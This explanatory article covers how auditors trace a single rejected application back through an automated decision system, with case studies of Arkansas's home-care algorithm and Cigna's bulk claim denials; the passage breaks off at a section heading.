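# Tracing one rejected application back through an automated system

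## How an auditor follows one decision backwards

Banks, insurers, benefit offices and immigration services now use software for much of the work of deciding on applications. A program may sort the files, look up records about the applicant, calculate a score or draft a decision for an employee to sign. In newer systems, a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) reads the applicant's documents and writes a summary or proposes an outcome. A rejected applicant usually sees only a letter or an on-screen message with a short reason for the refusal.

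An auditor can test an automated system by reading its documentation or by computing statistics over thousands of outcomes. The auditor can also take one real refusal and follow the records back, step by step, from the letter to the documents the applicant sent. "Backtracking" is a plain description of this procedure, not a term from the auditing profession. *Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968), an early handbook on auditing computer systems (EDP stands for electronic data processing), separates finding out what a system is supposed to do from checking whether it does that, and backtracking is a way of checking.

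In an invented case, a woman applies for a housing allowance that her city pays to people who earn less than 2,000 euros a month, not counting one-off payments. Her payslip shows regular pay of 1,850 euros and a one-off holiday payment of 400 euros. A language model reads the payslip and writes "monthly income 2,250" in a summary. The software compares 2,250 with 2,000 and proposes a refusal, and an officer who sees only the summary approves it. The letter gives "income above the limit" as the reason. Every step after the summary is consistent with the one before it, so an auditor can find the error only by comparing the summary with the payslip.

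### Vouching, forward tracing and walkthroughs

In an audit of company accounts, vouching means checking a recorded item against the earlier documents that support it. KPM's *How Do Auditors Verify Account Balances & Transactions?*, a short guide from an accounting firm, gives the example of a machine on a company's register of assets. The auditor asks for the seller's invoice. If there is no invoice, the machine may not exist; if the invoice shows a lower price, the register overstates the machine's value. Vouching is good at catching entries that have no supporting documents or that misstate what the documents show, but it does not catch omissions. If the company bought a second machine and never entered it in the register, the auditor has no reason to ask for its invoice.

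Forward tracing goes the other way, from the source document to the final record, to find what went missing in between. AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* therefore presents it as a test of completeness. Johnson notes in *For audit*, a diagram for accounting students, that the starting point depends on the account under examination and need not be a bank statement or a warehouse. For applications, the natural starting point is wherever they first arrive, such as the log of uploaded files or the post room register.

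Both directions matter even within a single case. Suppose the applicant for the housing allowance also uploaded a letter from her employer explaining the holiday payment, but the letter never reached the model. Vouching the summary against the payslip would expose the wrong income figure but not the missing letter, because nothing in the summary refers to it. The auditor would find the letter by starting from the upload log. So after working back to the source documents, an auditor should take everything the applicant sent and follow each item forward.

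Auditors of listed companies in the United States have a formal procedure, called a walkthrough, for following one item through a system. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors, describes it in *AS 2201* (2007), its standard on auditing internal controls. These controls are the checks a company builds into its procedures to prevent or catch errors. The auditor follows a transaction from where it begins through the company's processes, including its information systems, until it appears in the financial records, using the same documents and technology as the company's staff. At each important point, the auditor asks the staff what the procedures require, and usually also watches the work, inspects documents and repeats some of the checks. The questions should go beyond the one transaction so that the auditor also learns about other types of transaction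 the process handles.

A walkthrough follows a process forwards to show how it works and where a necessary control is missing, while backtracking starts from an outcome and tries to explain it. Both require the auditor to use the same documents and technology as the staff. In the housing case, the auditor needs to see the screen the officer saw, which showed the summary but not the payslip. A case file assembled afterwards with the payslip included would give a false picture of the approval.

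The closest official wording to backtracking is in the PCAOB's *AU 326.19*, a superseded American standard under which auditors tested accounting data partly by "retracing the procedural steps followed in the accounting process". From this work, auditors could conclude that the records were internally consistent, which ordinarily counts as evidence that the accounts are fair. The word "ordinarily" matters in the housing case, where the records are perfectly consistent from the summary onwards but don't show that the rejection was justified.

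### The audit trail

To follow a decision forwards or backwards, an auditor needs linked records, called the audit trail. Davis described the trail in a paper office as the documents, journals, ledgers and worksheets that let an auditor follow a transaction forward to a total or break a total down into its transactions. He pointed out that a business needed all of these records anyway. He thought the name misleading and suggested "management trail or inquiry trail", because managers use the trail far more than auditors do, for example when a customer wants a copy of the invoice behind a bill or a division manager wants the detail behind the entertainment account. With applications, too, the employee who answers complaints will presumably need the trail more often than any auditor.

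With computers, an audit trail was no longer guaranteed to exist. Davis explained that once clerks had transferred the source documents to punched cards or tape, the papers were no longer used in processing and might sit in an order that made them hard to find. A computer file could hold a current balance without the amounts that led to it, and listing the transactions, formerly a by-product of the work, now required a deliberate step at a recognisable cost. An early booklet on computer accounting, *In Line Electronic Accounting Internal Control and Audit Trail*, similarly warns that posting updated data over prior data automatically erases the prior data.

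In February 1964, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued *Rev. Proc. 64-12*, guidelines for taxpayers who kept their accounts on computers. It observed that tracing transactions might be impossible "unless the system is designed to provide audit trails", and required that an examiner be able to follow each one through the records, "back to the original source or forward to a final total". If a company did not print out transactions as it processed them, its system had to be able to reconstruct them. The company also had to keep a description of its programs and record important changes with their effective dates. The IRS accepted that these requirements might add cost, but thought the cost could be negligible compared with the expense of a system that could not support an old tax return.

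The requirement stayed in place in later years. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 80-42* (1980) repeated the wording for a tax on crude oil, and the IRS updated the guidelines in *Rev. Proc. 86-19* (1986), in 1991, and later in the procedure it publishes as *Automated records*. For electronic document storage, the IRS requires cross-references that create an audit trail between the general ledger and the source documents.

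These rules cover tax records, not decisions on loans or benefits, but the designers of any system that makes such decisions have the same choice between keeping the trail and being able to rebuild it. In 1964 rebuilding meant running a fixed program again on stored cards. A language model may give a different answer to the same input on a second run, and its supplier may have withdrawn the version that was used. A system that relies on one therefore depends much more on what its designers chose to store at the time.

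Davis also wanted the necessary records supplied routinely for accounts that attract many inquiries. Even for accounts that attract few, he still wanted some means of tracing to exist. Most refusals belong in the second group because few applicants ever ask for the file, and nobody knows in advance which of them will.

### The chain behind a rejection

Each step in the chain behind a decision is called a link. An auditor working backwards from a rejected application typically meets the notice, the approval, the recommendation, the model or agent step, the rule, the inputs and the source documents. In an agent step, a language model reads material, possibly using tools such as a search or a database query, and produces a summary, score, recommendation or action. A recommendation proposes a decision but does not put it into effect. Approval is the act by which an authorised person or system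 puts a decision into effect, including a rejection. A snapshot is a stored copy of exactly what a step received or showed at the time.

| Link | The auditor's question | Evidence | What counts as a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Which decision does this letter belong to, and is its reason the reason on file? | The letter as sent, with case number and date; the stored decision | The two reasons differ, or no stored decision matches the letter |
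| Approval | Who or what gave the refusal effect, with what authority, and after seeing what? | Sign-off entry with name, time and role; snapshot of the screen | No identifiable approver, an approver without authority, or one who never had the material on which the decision turned |
| Recommendation | What did the system propose, and did anyone change it? | The proposal as first produced; later edits with times and names | Only the final outcome survives |
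| Model or agent step | What did the model receive, and what did it produce? | Snapshots of input and output; model version; results of any tool it used | The output contains a fact that the input lacks, or nobody kept the input |
| Rule and its version | Which rule was in force that day, and does it match the law or policy behind it? | Rule text or code with effective dates; authorisation of changes | The organisation can produce only today's rule, or the rule departs from the policy |
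| Inputs | Where did each value come from? | Values with source and time, including data from outside suppliers | A value has no known origin, or belongs to another person |
| Source documents | What did the applicant send? | Original files; upload log or post register | A document is missing, went unread, or contradicts the recorded value |

Some real systems have no human approver, and others have several agent steps in a row. The trail also branches, since one recommendation may rest on six inputs, each with its own supporting documents. A sensible auditor starts with the branch for the reason stated in the refusal notice, then checks the others, because the stated reason may not be what decided the case.

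Auditors should examine the rule itself more closely than they usually do, because a program can apply a rule correctly and still reject the wrong people if whoever wrote the rule misread the policy. Checking the arithmetic will not reveal that mistake, so the auditor has to compare the rule with the version of the statute or contract that was in force on the day of the decision. Davis considered authorising programs and program changes as important as authorising input data, since both are integral parts of the processing.

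A break can be a contradiction, like 2,250 euros against 1,850, or a missing record. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, auditors who cannot check an item in a sample should consider why and ordinarily count it as a departure from the prescribed procedure. In tests of account balances, they must also consider whether the reason has implications for the integrity of management or employees. The PCAOB also cautions that a payment with no evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised. Similarly, a refusal with no recorded approver is not necessarily wrong, but the organisation cannot show who made it or on what basis.

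### Records made at the time and explanations made later

When the auditor reaches a gap, someone will often offer to explain it. The officer may remember the case, or the supplier may describe how the software would have handled it. Such explanations are evidence from inquiry. The PCAOB's control standard lists the kinds of evidence from least to most persuasive as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance (doing the check again oneself). It adds that inquiry alone is never enough to support a conclusion that a control is effective.

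In the housing case, an officer who tells the auditor "I always look at the payslip" is answering an inquiry. A log entry showing that the officer opened the payslip at 9:42 and approved the refusal at 9:44 is a document the auditor can inspect. Better still, the auditor can re-perform the check by reading the payslip, working out the income and comparing the result with the summary. The equivalent for the agent step is replay, which means running the recorded step again under the recorded conditions to see whether it gives the same result.

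A language model complicates the audit because it will produce an explanation on request. If someone asks the model in June why it overstated an income in March, it generates new text from the June question and any material supplied with it. Unless the March input and output survive, nothing connects that text to what happened in March, however plausible it sounds. A rationale that the system stored in March with the summary is better evidence because it dates from the decision, but it records only what the model wrote, which may not be what determined the result. The auditor can still check its factual claims. For example, if the rationale mentions two regular payments of equal size and the payslip shows one, the auditor has found a contradiction.

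Later explanations are still useful as leads. If the officer remembers a second document, the auditor can look for it in the upload log. The same caution applies to documents that look original, because staff can write a case note after a complaint arrives. The auditor therefore needs to know who or what created each record, and when.

### Choosing the case

What a trace can prove depends heavily on how the auditor got the case. The simplest defensible method is a random draw in which every refusal has a chance of selection. This requires a complete list of refusals, which is easy to get wrong. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* guidance on testing journal entries (individual bookkeeping postings) lists several failings, including not testing whether the population of entries was complete. If a benefit office codes some refusals as "withdrawn by applicant", a list of refusals will omit them, and so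 will any sample from it.

An auditor who starts from a complaint is much more likely to find a fault than one who starts from a random file, because the applicant has kept copies, knows the facts and can point to the false sentence in the letter. However, people who complain are not representative of everyone the system refused. They may have stronger cases, more time or a lawyer. Ten justified complaints therefore prove ten faults, but the auditor cannot use them to estimate how often faults occur.

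The auditor can also choose an outlier, such as a refusal of someone whose circumstances closely match those of people who got the allowance, or a decision that took two seconds when most take a day. This is a good way to test a suspicion about a particular link, but it gives no estimate of frequency either, since the auditor picked the case for being unusual. The PCAOB's sampling standard excludes items that the auditor has decided to examine individually from the items subject to sampling. An auditor may also examine a few transactions simply to understand how an organisation works, and the sampling rules do not apply to that.

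### How many cases it takes to catch a fault

For random draws the chance of success is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of refusals that contain a certain defect. One randomly drawn case is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. If the population is large, *n* draws are practically independent, so all of them are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one case contains the defect is therefore

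1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of refusals with the defect | 1 case | 25 cases | 59 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 22% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 72% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

If 5% of decisions are defective, one randomly chosen case has a 5% chance of showing the fault, 25 cases have a chance of about 72%, and 59 is the smallest number that reaches 95%. This agrees with professional practice. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and tests 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low; if they find two or more, they may conclude that it is too high. The size of the population has virtually no effect on the required sample unless the population is very small, so roughly 60 cases are enough for ten thousand refusals or a million. Rarer defects require larger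 samples; at a defect rate of 1%, reaching 95% takes 299 cases.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises the defect whenever it is there. The risk of examining an error without recognising it is part of what auditors call nonsampling risk, and a larger sample does not make any single check more reliable. If the auditor spots the defect only half the time, the effective rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and checking 59 cases gives about a 78% chance of finding it at least once, instead of 95%. This is a serious possibility with automated decisions, because an error at the agent step can look like an ordinary sentence in the summary, and an auditor who reads no further than the summary will miss it in every file.

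### What a single case can and cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a fault exists. The PCAOB notes in its standards that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. If the officer approved the housing refusal without access to the payslip, the approval did not protect this applicant from a misread payslip, even if every other refusal was correct.

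An auditor who traces one refusal learns little about how common a fault is. If the auditor draws a refusal at random and finds a fault, the true rate is between 5% and 100% at the 95% confidence level, because a rate below 5% would produce that result less than one time in twenty. If the refusal has no fault, the auditor can rule out only rates above 95%. These limits don't hold for a case that came from a complaint, because it wasn't drawn at random.

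Sometimes a trace shows which applicants a fault affected without any sampling. If the auditor finds that the city's software sets the income limit at 1,800 euros when the regulation sets it at 2,000, the error affects everyone with an income between those figures who was assessed while that version was in use, and the city can count them. A language model's misreading is harder to generalize from, since the model may read the next payslip correctly. Davis noted that an auditor who follows selected transactions from input to output is testing processed items and can only infer from them what the program does. The trace also leaves unexamined any branches of the program that the case never entered.

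When an auditor finds an error in one refusal, the organisation will often call it a one-off. Under the sampling standard of Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), auditors may treat an error in a sample as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and they must first do further work to obtain a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the rest of the population. That seems the right default for automated decisions too, because the same software handles every file.

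Even an auditor who traces every recorded rejection will miss wrongful approvals and applications that disappeared before a decision. A file may not open, or a case may sit in an error queue while the applicant waits for a letter. The PCAOB notes that sampling recorded items in accounts cannot reveal omitted ones, so an auditor looking for unrecorded sales should start from the shipping documents. Similarly, an auditor looking for lost applications should start from the upload log and check that each application ended in a decision or on a list of errors that somebody follows up.

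Discrimination is usually invisible in a single file too. Suppose the city refuses 30 of every 100 applicants born abroad and 15 of every 100 born in the country, with similar incomes in both groups. Each of the 30 files may hold an unbroken chain and a reason that sounds acceptable on its own. The disparity appears only when someone compares many applicants in similar circumstances, including those who got the allowance. One trace could be enough if the system uses the protected characteristic openly, for example in a rule that takes country of birth as an input. Otherwise the auditor has to make the comparison first, and can then trace matched cases from both groups backwards to look for the link where their treatment begins to differ.

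## Arkansas: a cut in home care traced to the software's rules

In October 2016, a lawyer and an expert witness in an Arkansas courtroom traced a cut in one woman's home care to a mistake in the software that had set her hours. The state's Department of Human Services runs ARChoices, a programme within Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. ARChoices pays for carers to visit people whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. From January 2016, a nurse still asked the assessment questions, but an algorithm set the hours.

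*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), a report for the news site The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help to get out of bed, use the bathroom and bathe. Under the old system, a nurse had given her 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her she would now get 32 hours, a 43% cut, although her condition had not improved. The department found in May 2016 that the new system had reduced the hours of 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, according to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas guide for people appealing such cuts.

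### From the hours back to the answers

Someone tracing Dobbs's 32 hours back would find that no person with any real say had approved them. The nurse could no longer change the number. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who took up the cases, told Lecher that nurses said, "It's not me; it's the computer."

The algorithm, called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of care hours. The nurse asked more than 280 questions, but only about 60 of the answers affected the grouping. Those answers covered diagnoses such as cerebral palsy and diabetes, treatments such as dialysis, devices such as ventilators, and how much help the person needed with a few daily tasks. The Canadian Institute for Health Information publishes a version of the same system, and its *RUG-III-HC Grouping Methodology* (2017) places the groups in seven clinical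 categories, ordered from the most resource-intensive to the least.

A much simpler, invented rule shows how one answer can move a person to another group. A nurse scores each of four tasks from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence): moving in bed, using the toilet, getting on and off it, and eating. People with cerebral palsy whose scores add up to 14 or more go into group A and get 45 hours a week. Everyone else goes into group B and gets 30.

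| Assessment | Scores for the four tasks | Total | Does the program register cerebral palsy? | Group | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 4, 4, 2 | 14 | Yes | A | 45 |
| One answer lower | 4, 4, 3, 2 | 13 | Yes | B | 30 |
| Original answers, faulty code | 4, 4, 4, 2 | 14 | No | B | 30 |

In the second row, the nurse scores the woman's need for help getting on and off the toilet as 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 ("extensive assistance"), and she loses 15 hours of care a week. The real algorithm had similar thresholds. Lecher reports that for some people, a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a few items meant losing dozens of hours a month. Fries, the algorithm's designer, did not dispute this and said such systems always have people at the margin.

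The third row has the same result as the second, and the letter to the woman might look the same too, but an auditor needs different checks to find the two faults. Comparing the nurse's answers with medical records, or with what a family member saw, would expose a wrong 3. To find the faulty code, the auditor has to take the recorded answers as given and work through the rule by hand.

Some answers were accurate but misleading. De Liban found an assessment that recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. He also said that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours by moving them to a different category, but Fries denied this.

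### The hand calculation in court

De Liban first heard about the cuts from Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy whose mother had given up her job to look after him. In 2016 Legal Aid sued the department in federal court on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) records that the judge found Ledgerwood lacked standing but ordered the department not to reduce Jacobs's benefits until he had decided the case. When the lawsuit began, the lawyers knew there was some new computer system, but they learned about the mathematics behind it only later.

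At the trial, De Liban questioned Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor and president of InterRAI, the non-profit group of researchers that designed the assessment system. He asked whether Fries could sort a person into a category himself, using their assessment. De Liban later told Lecher that he wanted to know which changes had triggered the reduction, so he does not seem to have been looking for a software fault. Fries went through Jacobs's numbers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the department had been using the wrong calculation and would restore her hours.

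A software vendor, the Center for Information Management, made the mistake by installing a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Its president, Douglas Zimmer, told Lecher that as far as the company knew it was doing things the right way, and New York used the same version. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. He would not call it an error and considered the choice between the versions very marginal, although his report rated the more widely used one a slightly better match for Arkansas. He may be right clinically, but for an auditor the omission is still a break at the rule link, because the state's own lawyer said the software was running the wrong calculation.

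The vendor admitted a separate error in how the program coded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The error seems to have come to light after the federal trial. Dobbs's hours had gone back up after the ruling and down again once the state had rewritten its notices, and she appealed. De Liban says the department (DHS) quietly restored her hours around the time the cerebral palsy problem emerged, and he suspects a connection. Lecher does not give her care group or her answers, so the coding error is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of her cut. Correct code might not have returned her to 56 hours either, since Arkansas Online's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that most recipients could get fewer than 40 under the algorithm.

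Mistakes in turning policy into code had happened before. Lecher cites the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron's account of Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system in the mid-2000s. Among other things, the system denied Medicaid to pregnant women.

### Why the calculation was possible

Fries could check the result by hand because the algorithm was a fixed series of tests that fitted on about 20 printed pages, and the same answers always led to the same group. No one can work out a language model's output on paper from a written rule.

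It also mattered that Fries used his own knowledge of the rule and not the vendor's program. If the department had run Jacobs's answers through its software again, it would have got the same wrong group, and the matching results might have looked like confirmation. An auditor who recomputes a fixed rule should therefore start from the rule as the organisation adopted it. If the hand result differs from the stored one, the fault is in the code or the choice of version. If they agree, the answers or the rule itself may still be wrong.

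An auditor can do little with a fixed rule they cannot see. Around 2011, Idaho introduced its own formula for home-care funds, and some people's allocations fell by as much as 42%. When they asked how the state had calculated the figures, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2012, and it emerged only then that the state had built the formula on deeply flawed data and thrown most of that data away. The ACLU's Richard Eppink said that officials hearing appeals would look at the result and decide that they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question it.

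Arkansas could have found its coding faults before it cut anyone's hours. CIHI's *Home care grouping methodology* lists program code, detailed flowcharts and a file of test data among the materials for the Canadian version. An agency can run test cases through a vendor's software and compare the groups it assigns with the correct ones. This would catch a badly coded diagnosis if some of the test cases include it.

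### What officials could not explain

Craig Cloud, who headed the Arkansas Department of Human Services division responsible for ARChoices, and high-ranking members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it and knew of no one in the department who could. The *Financial Impact Statement* that Cloud completed for the new programme lists two purposes, to raise an hourly rate for personal care and to merge two older programmes. Neither purpose concerns how the state would set a person's hours.

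The number of hours assigned to each group could not be traced to its source. The algorithm determined a person's group and how much care one group should get relative to another, but the state chose the actual hours. According to Legal Aid's guide, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set them. The research behind the groups survives. *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care*, by Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman, derives the home-care version from a sample of 804 clients in Michigan. With the rule and the answers, an auditor could show that Dobbs belonged in a particular group, but nobody could show why that group's hours were enough for someone who could not get out of bed alone.

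The loss matters because De Liban's larger complaint was that people did not get enough help even when the software worked, which correcting the code would not have solved.

### What the trace cost

Fries did the calculation during the trial, but getting to that point took almost ten months from the launch of the algorithm. De Liban told the court that it had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars. Jacobs died eleven days after she won. After the trial, the judge awarded Legal Aid $83,787 in fees and costs, about half of what it had asked for, according to Andy Davis in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

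The ordinary appeals process was cheaper but did not find the faults. By one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients arguing procedural points. De Liban thinks it very possible that some of the others had errors in their cases without knowing it. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that even a successful appeal changes only one person's hours and leaves the algorithm as it was.

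When the cerebral palsy error emerged, officials discussed in internal emails whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cut. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software problem that the department itself had not noticed. One official eventually wrote that compensating people for care they had needed but not received felt like the right thing to do. This seems the only defensible answer, since the department, unlike the beneficiaries, had the software and the list of people with the diagnosis.

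### The case for consistency

Arkansas officials said the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a spokesperson called the new assessment "much more objective". Officials also said a substantial share of people had gained hours. Beneficiaries replied that the state had produced no evidence of bias among nurses and no figures on the size of the increases or cuts.

The federal government supported the state on this point. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says in *Court Ordered Information* that federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. In June 2018 one of those officials wrote that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban answered that federal rules did not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 Arkansas had combined an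 electronic assessment with the nurse's judgement.

The algorithm made the step from answers to hours consistent, but the answers still depended on a nurse's judgement of whether help was "limited" or "extensive". De Liban says he found wildly different scores for the same people in the same condition, whereas Fries says studies suggest this rarely happens. Even a rare disagreement can harm someone if one point moves them across a threshold. The algorithm's consistency also meant that the software's mistakes applied to everyone with the same diagnosis.

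The state's argument still has some merit. Two nurses might have given Dobbs different numbers of hours, and no auditor could have recomputed the original 56. Fries argued that a formula backed by studies lets officials do what they can with limited money. He had also advised letting people adjust the results and protecting existing beneficiaries from sudden cuts, but he says Arkansas ignored this. If a nurse could have overridden the result and had to record why, the state would have kept most of the consistency and Dobbs would have had someone to persuade.

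### What the courts ordered and what came next

Jacobs got her hours back because the wrong calculation was found, but the court orders rested on other grounds. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs because the state had not given her adequate notice of the change. It ruled for the state on her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards. Afterwards the department began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, so they could do part of the trace without a lawsuit.

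In January 2017, seven beneficiaries sued in state court over how the department had adopted the rule. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), they had been getting 40 to 56 hours of care a week and had lost 43% on average, and some had gone without meals or sat in their own waste. A judge temporarily stopped the department from reducing their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November. In May 2018, the judge ruled that the public notice of the rule had not disclosed the change in method, and he barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

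The department responded with an emergency rule that brought the same method back. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. By June 2018, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people were due for their annual assessment. The Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019 and held that the department had adopted the emergency rule lawfully, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

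By then the state had changed its approach. Arkansas Online's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals* describes a plan to scrap the care groups and calculate each person's hours from the estimated minutes of help per task, with annual limits on cost. This seems easier to trace, because a person can dispute the minutes for a bath more readily than a place in one of 23 groups, but the disputes continued. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought the first algorithm, says that the new system classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and that for many of them the cuts took effect before they could appeal.

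Citing a September 2026 NBC News report, the disabled writer Dow (2026) says that almost 900 disabled people in Nebraska have faced similar cuts, and that families there describe assessments full of mistakes.

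## Cigna: an insurance denial traced to a doctor's bulk sign-off

The Arkansas nurses could not change the computer's result, but at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, the doctor who signed the refusal had the authority to decide. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum, a business news service, traced one such refusal from the patient's letter back into the company. They reported that Cigna's doctors were signing denials in bulk without opening the patients' files.

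The patient was Nick van Terheyden, a 58-year-old physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test in autumn 2021 confirmed it. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Dr Cheryl Dopke, one of Cigna's medical directors (doctors it employs to review claims), had signed the denial letter. Van Terheyden found the wording vague and suspected she had not taken much care.

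### From the letter back to the list

According to internal records that the reporters saw, van Terheyden's claim was one of roughly 60,000 that Dopke denied in a single month of 2022. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed off denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took 10 seconds. ProPublica does not identify the batch that contained van Terheyden's claim, so the published account traces the denial to a month and a method, but not to a specific sign-off.

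The denials in each batch came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Dr Alan Muney, a former chief medical officer of Cigna, and his team had drawn up a list of tests and procedures the company would accept for particular illnesses. When the test or procedure in a claim was not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the system marked the claim for denial and passed it to a medical director to sign.

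As an invented example, suppose the list accepted a vitamin D test only for osteoporosis and kidney disease. A claim with the diagnosis "bone pain" would fail, whatever the patient's file contained, because the program would compare only the test and diagnosis codes. To check van Terheyden's denial, an auditor would need the diagnosis code his doctor submitted and the list in force that day, but ProPublica gives neither.

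The reporters did find out how another test got onto the list. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the file. Officials estimated that adding it to PxDx would let the company turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered, and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged in a presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. ProPublica's quotes from the presentation include no medical reason for the change, and an auditor examining the rule should ask for one.

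Before PxDx, a nurse screened a claim and a doctor reviewed it, and a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. The tests often cost no more than that, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay the claims, according to Muney. Bulk denials removed most of the processing cost.

Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor, Barry Brenner, upheld the refusal in April 2022 because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. A deficiency would have been hard to document without a test. Van Terheyden then took the case to an outside reviewer, a doctor who read his medical record and noted that the test had confirmed the deficiency and a risk of fractures. The reviewer found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid for it.

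Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look at the other 285,000 again.

### What the signature proves

An approval record for van Terheyden's claim would presumably contain Dopke's name, her role and the time of the denial. If nobody else could use her account, the record would prove who put the denial into effect, when they did it, and that they had the authority to.

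The approval record does not prove that Dopke opened the file, so the auditor needs an access log or a snapshot of her screen. If the log covers every way of viewing a file and has no entry before the sign-off, she decided without opening it. If there is an entry, she opened the file but may still have overlooked something in it, just as a Canadian immigration officer missed an invented fact about an applicant when checking a decision.

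The reporters published no access log. They relied on former employees, most of them anonymous, and on Muney, who said that PxDx denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Auditors would class these statements as evidence from inquiry, the weakest kind. But Muney's deserves more weight than most because he helped develop the system and was defending it. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but declined to give details. The number of claims each doctor signed is a way to check this without relying on anyone's account.

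### Testing a review against the clock

A batch signature alone doesn't prove that a doctor skipped the review. She could read 50 files during the morning and sign them all at noon, and every record would carry the same time. But the reading still has to fit into her working hours, so if she signs *n* claims in *T* seconds of working time, she can spend an average of at most *T* / *n* seconds on each.

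Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases each had handled. According to these figures, Dopke denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Dr Richard Capek handled more than 80,000 in the same two months, and Dr Paul Rossi denied more than 63,000 in two months early that year. The table assumes that each doctor worked 20 eight-hour days (576,000 seconds) a month and did nothing but review these claims.

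| Doctor | Denials in two months | Average per month | Longest possible average review | Hours per month at 1.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopke | 121,000 | 60,500 | 9.5 seconds | 20 |
| Capek | more than 80,000 | more than 40,000 | 14.4 seconds | 13 |
| Rossi | more than 63,000 | more than 31,500 | 18.3 seconds | 11 |

Dopke had 9.5 seconds for each claim (576,000 seconds divided by 60,500 claims). If she had worked twelve hours a day on all 59 days of the two months, she would have had 21 seconds per claim. Nobody can open a patient's file, read the notes and compare them with a coverage policy in that time.

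Dopke may have read a few files carefully and signed the rest unread, so an average can't show what happened to one claim. But if a proper review takes five minutes, she had time for at most 1,920 in a month, or about 3% of her denials. Van Terheyden's claim very probably didn't get a proper review unless something singled it out.

This calculation assumes that the scorecard counted denials. The column heading was only "PxDx", but former Cigna doctors said the figures were total denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

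The reported average was much lower than these limits. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. The former doctor's figure of 10 seconds for 50 claims works out to 0.2 seconds each, so the average may include time between batches.

The article's web page has a live counter of how many claims Cigna could have denied while the reader was on the page, but the counter probably inverts the rate. A saved copy published by the North Dakota Legislature (2025) shows 6,618 claims after 5,515 seconds, or 1.2 claims per second. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the counter would have shown about 4,600, though either rate is too fast for anyone to read a claim.

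An auditor inside the company could learn more from the sign-off log than from monthly totals. Suppose it records a doctor signing batches of 50 claims at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02. Unless she had read the files earlier, she had at most 1.2 seconds per claim in the second and third batches. The auditor can check for earlier reading by looking for 150 file openings before 10:00 and adding up how long the files were open. Very short review times can show that a claimed review did not happen, but long ones cannot show that a doctor thought about the case, because she may have left the file open while she answered the phone.

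### What Cigna's reply answers

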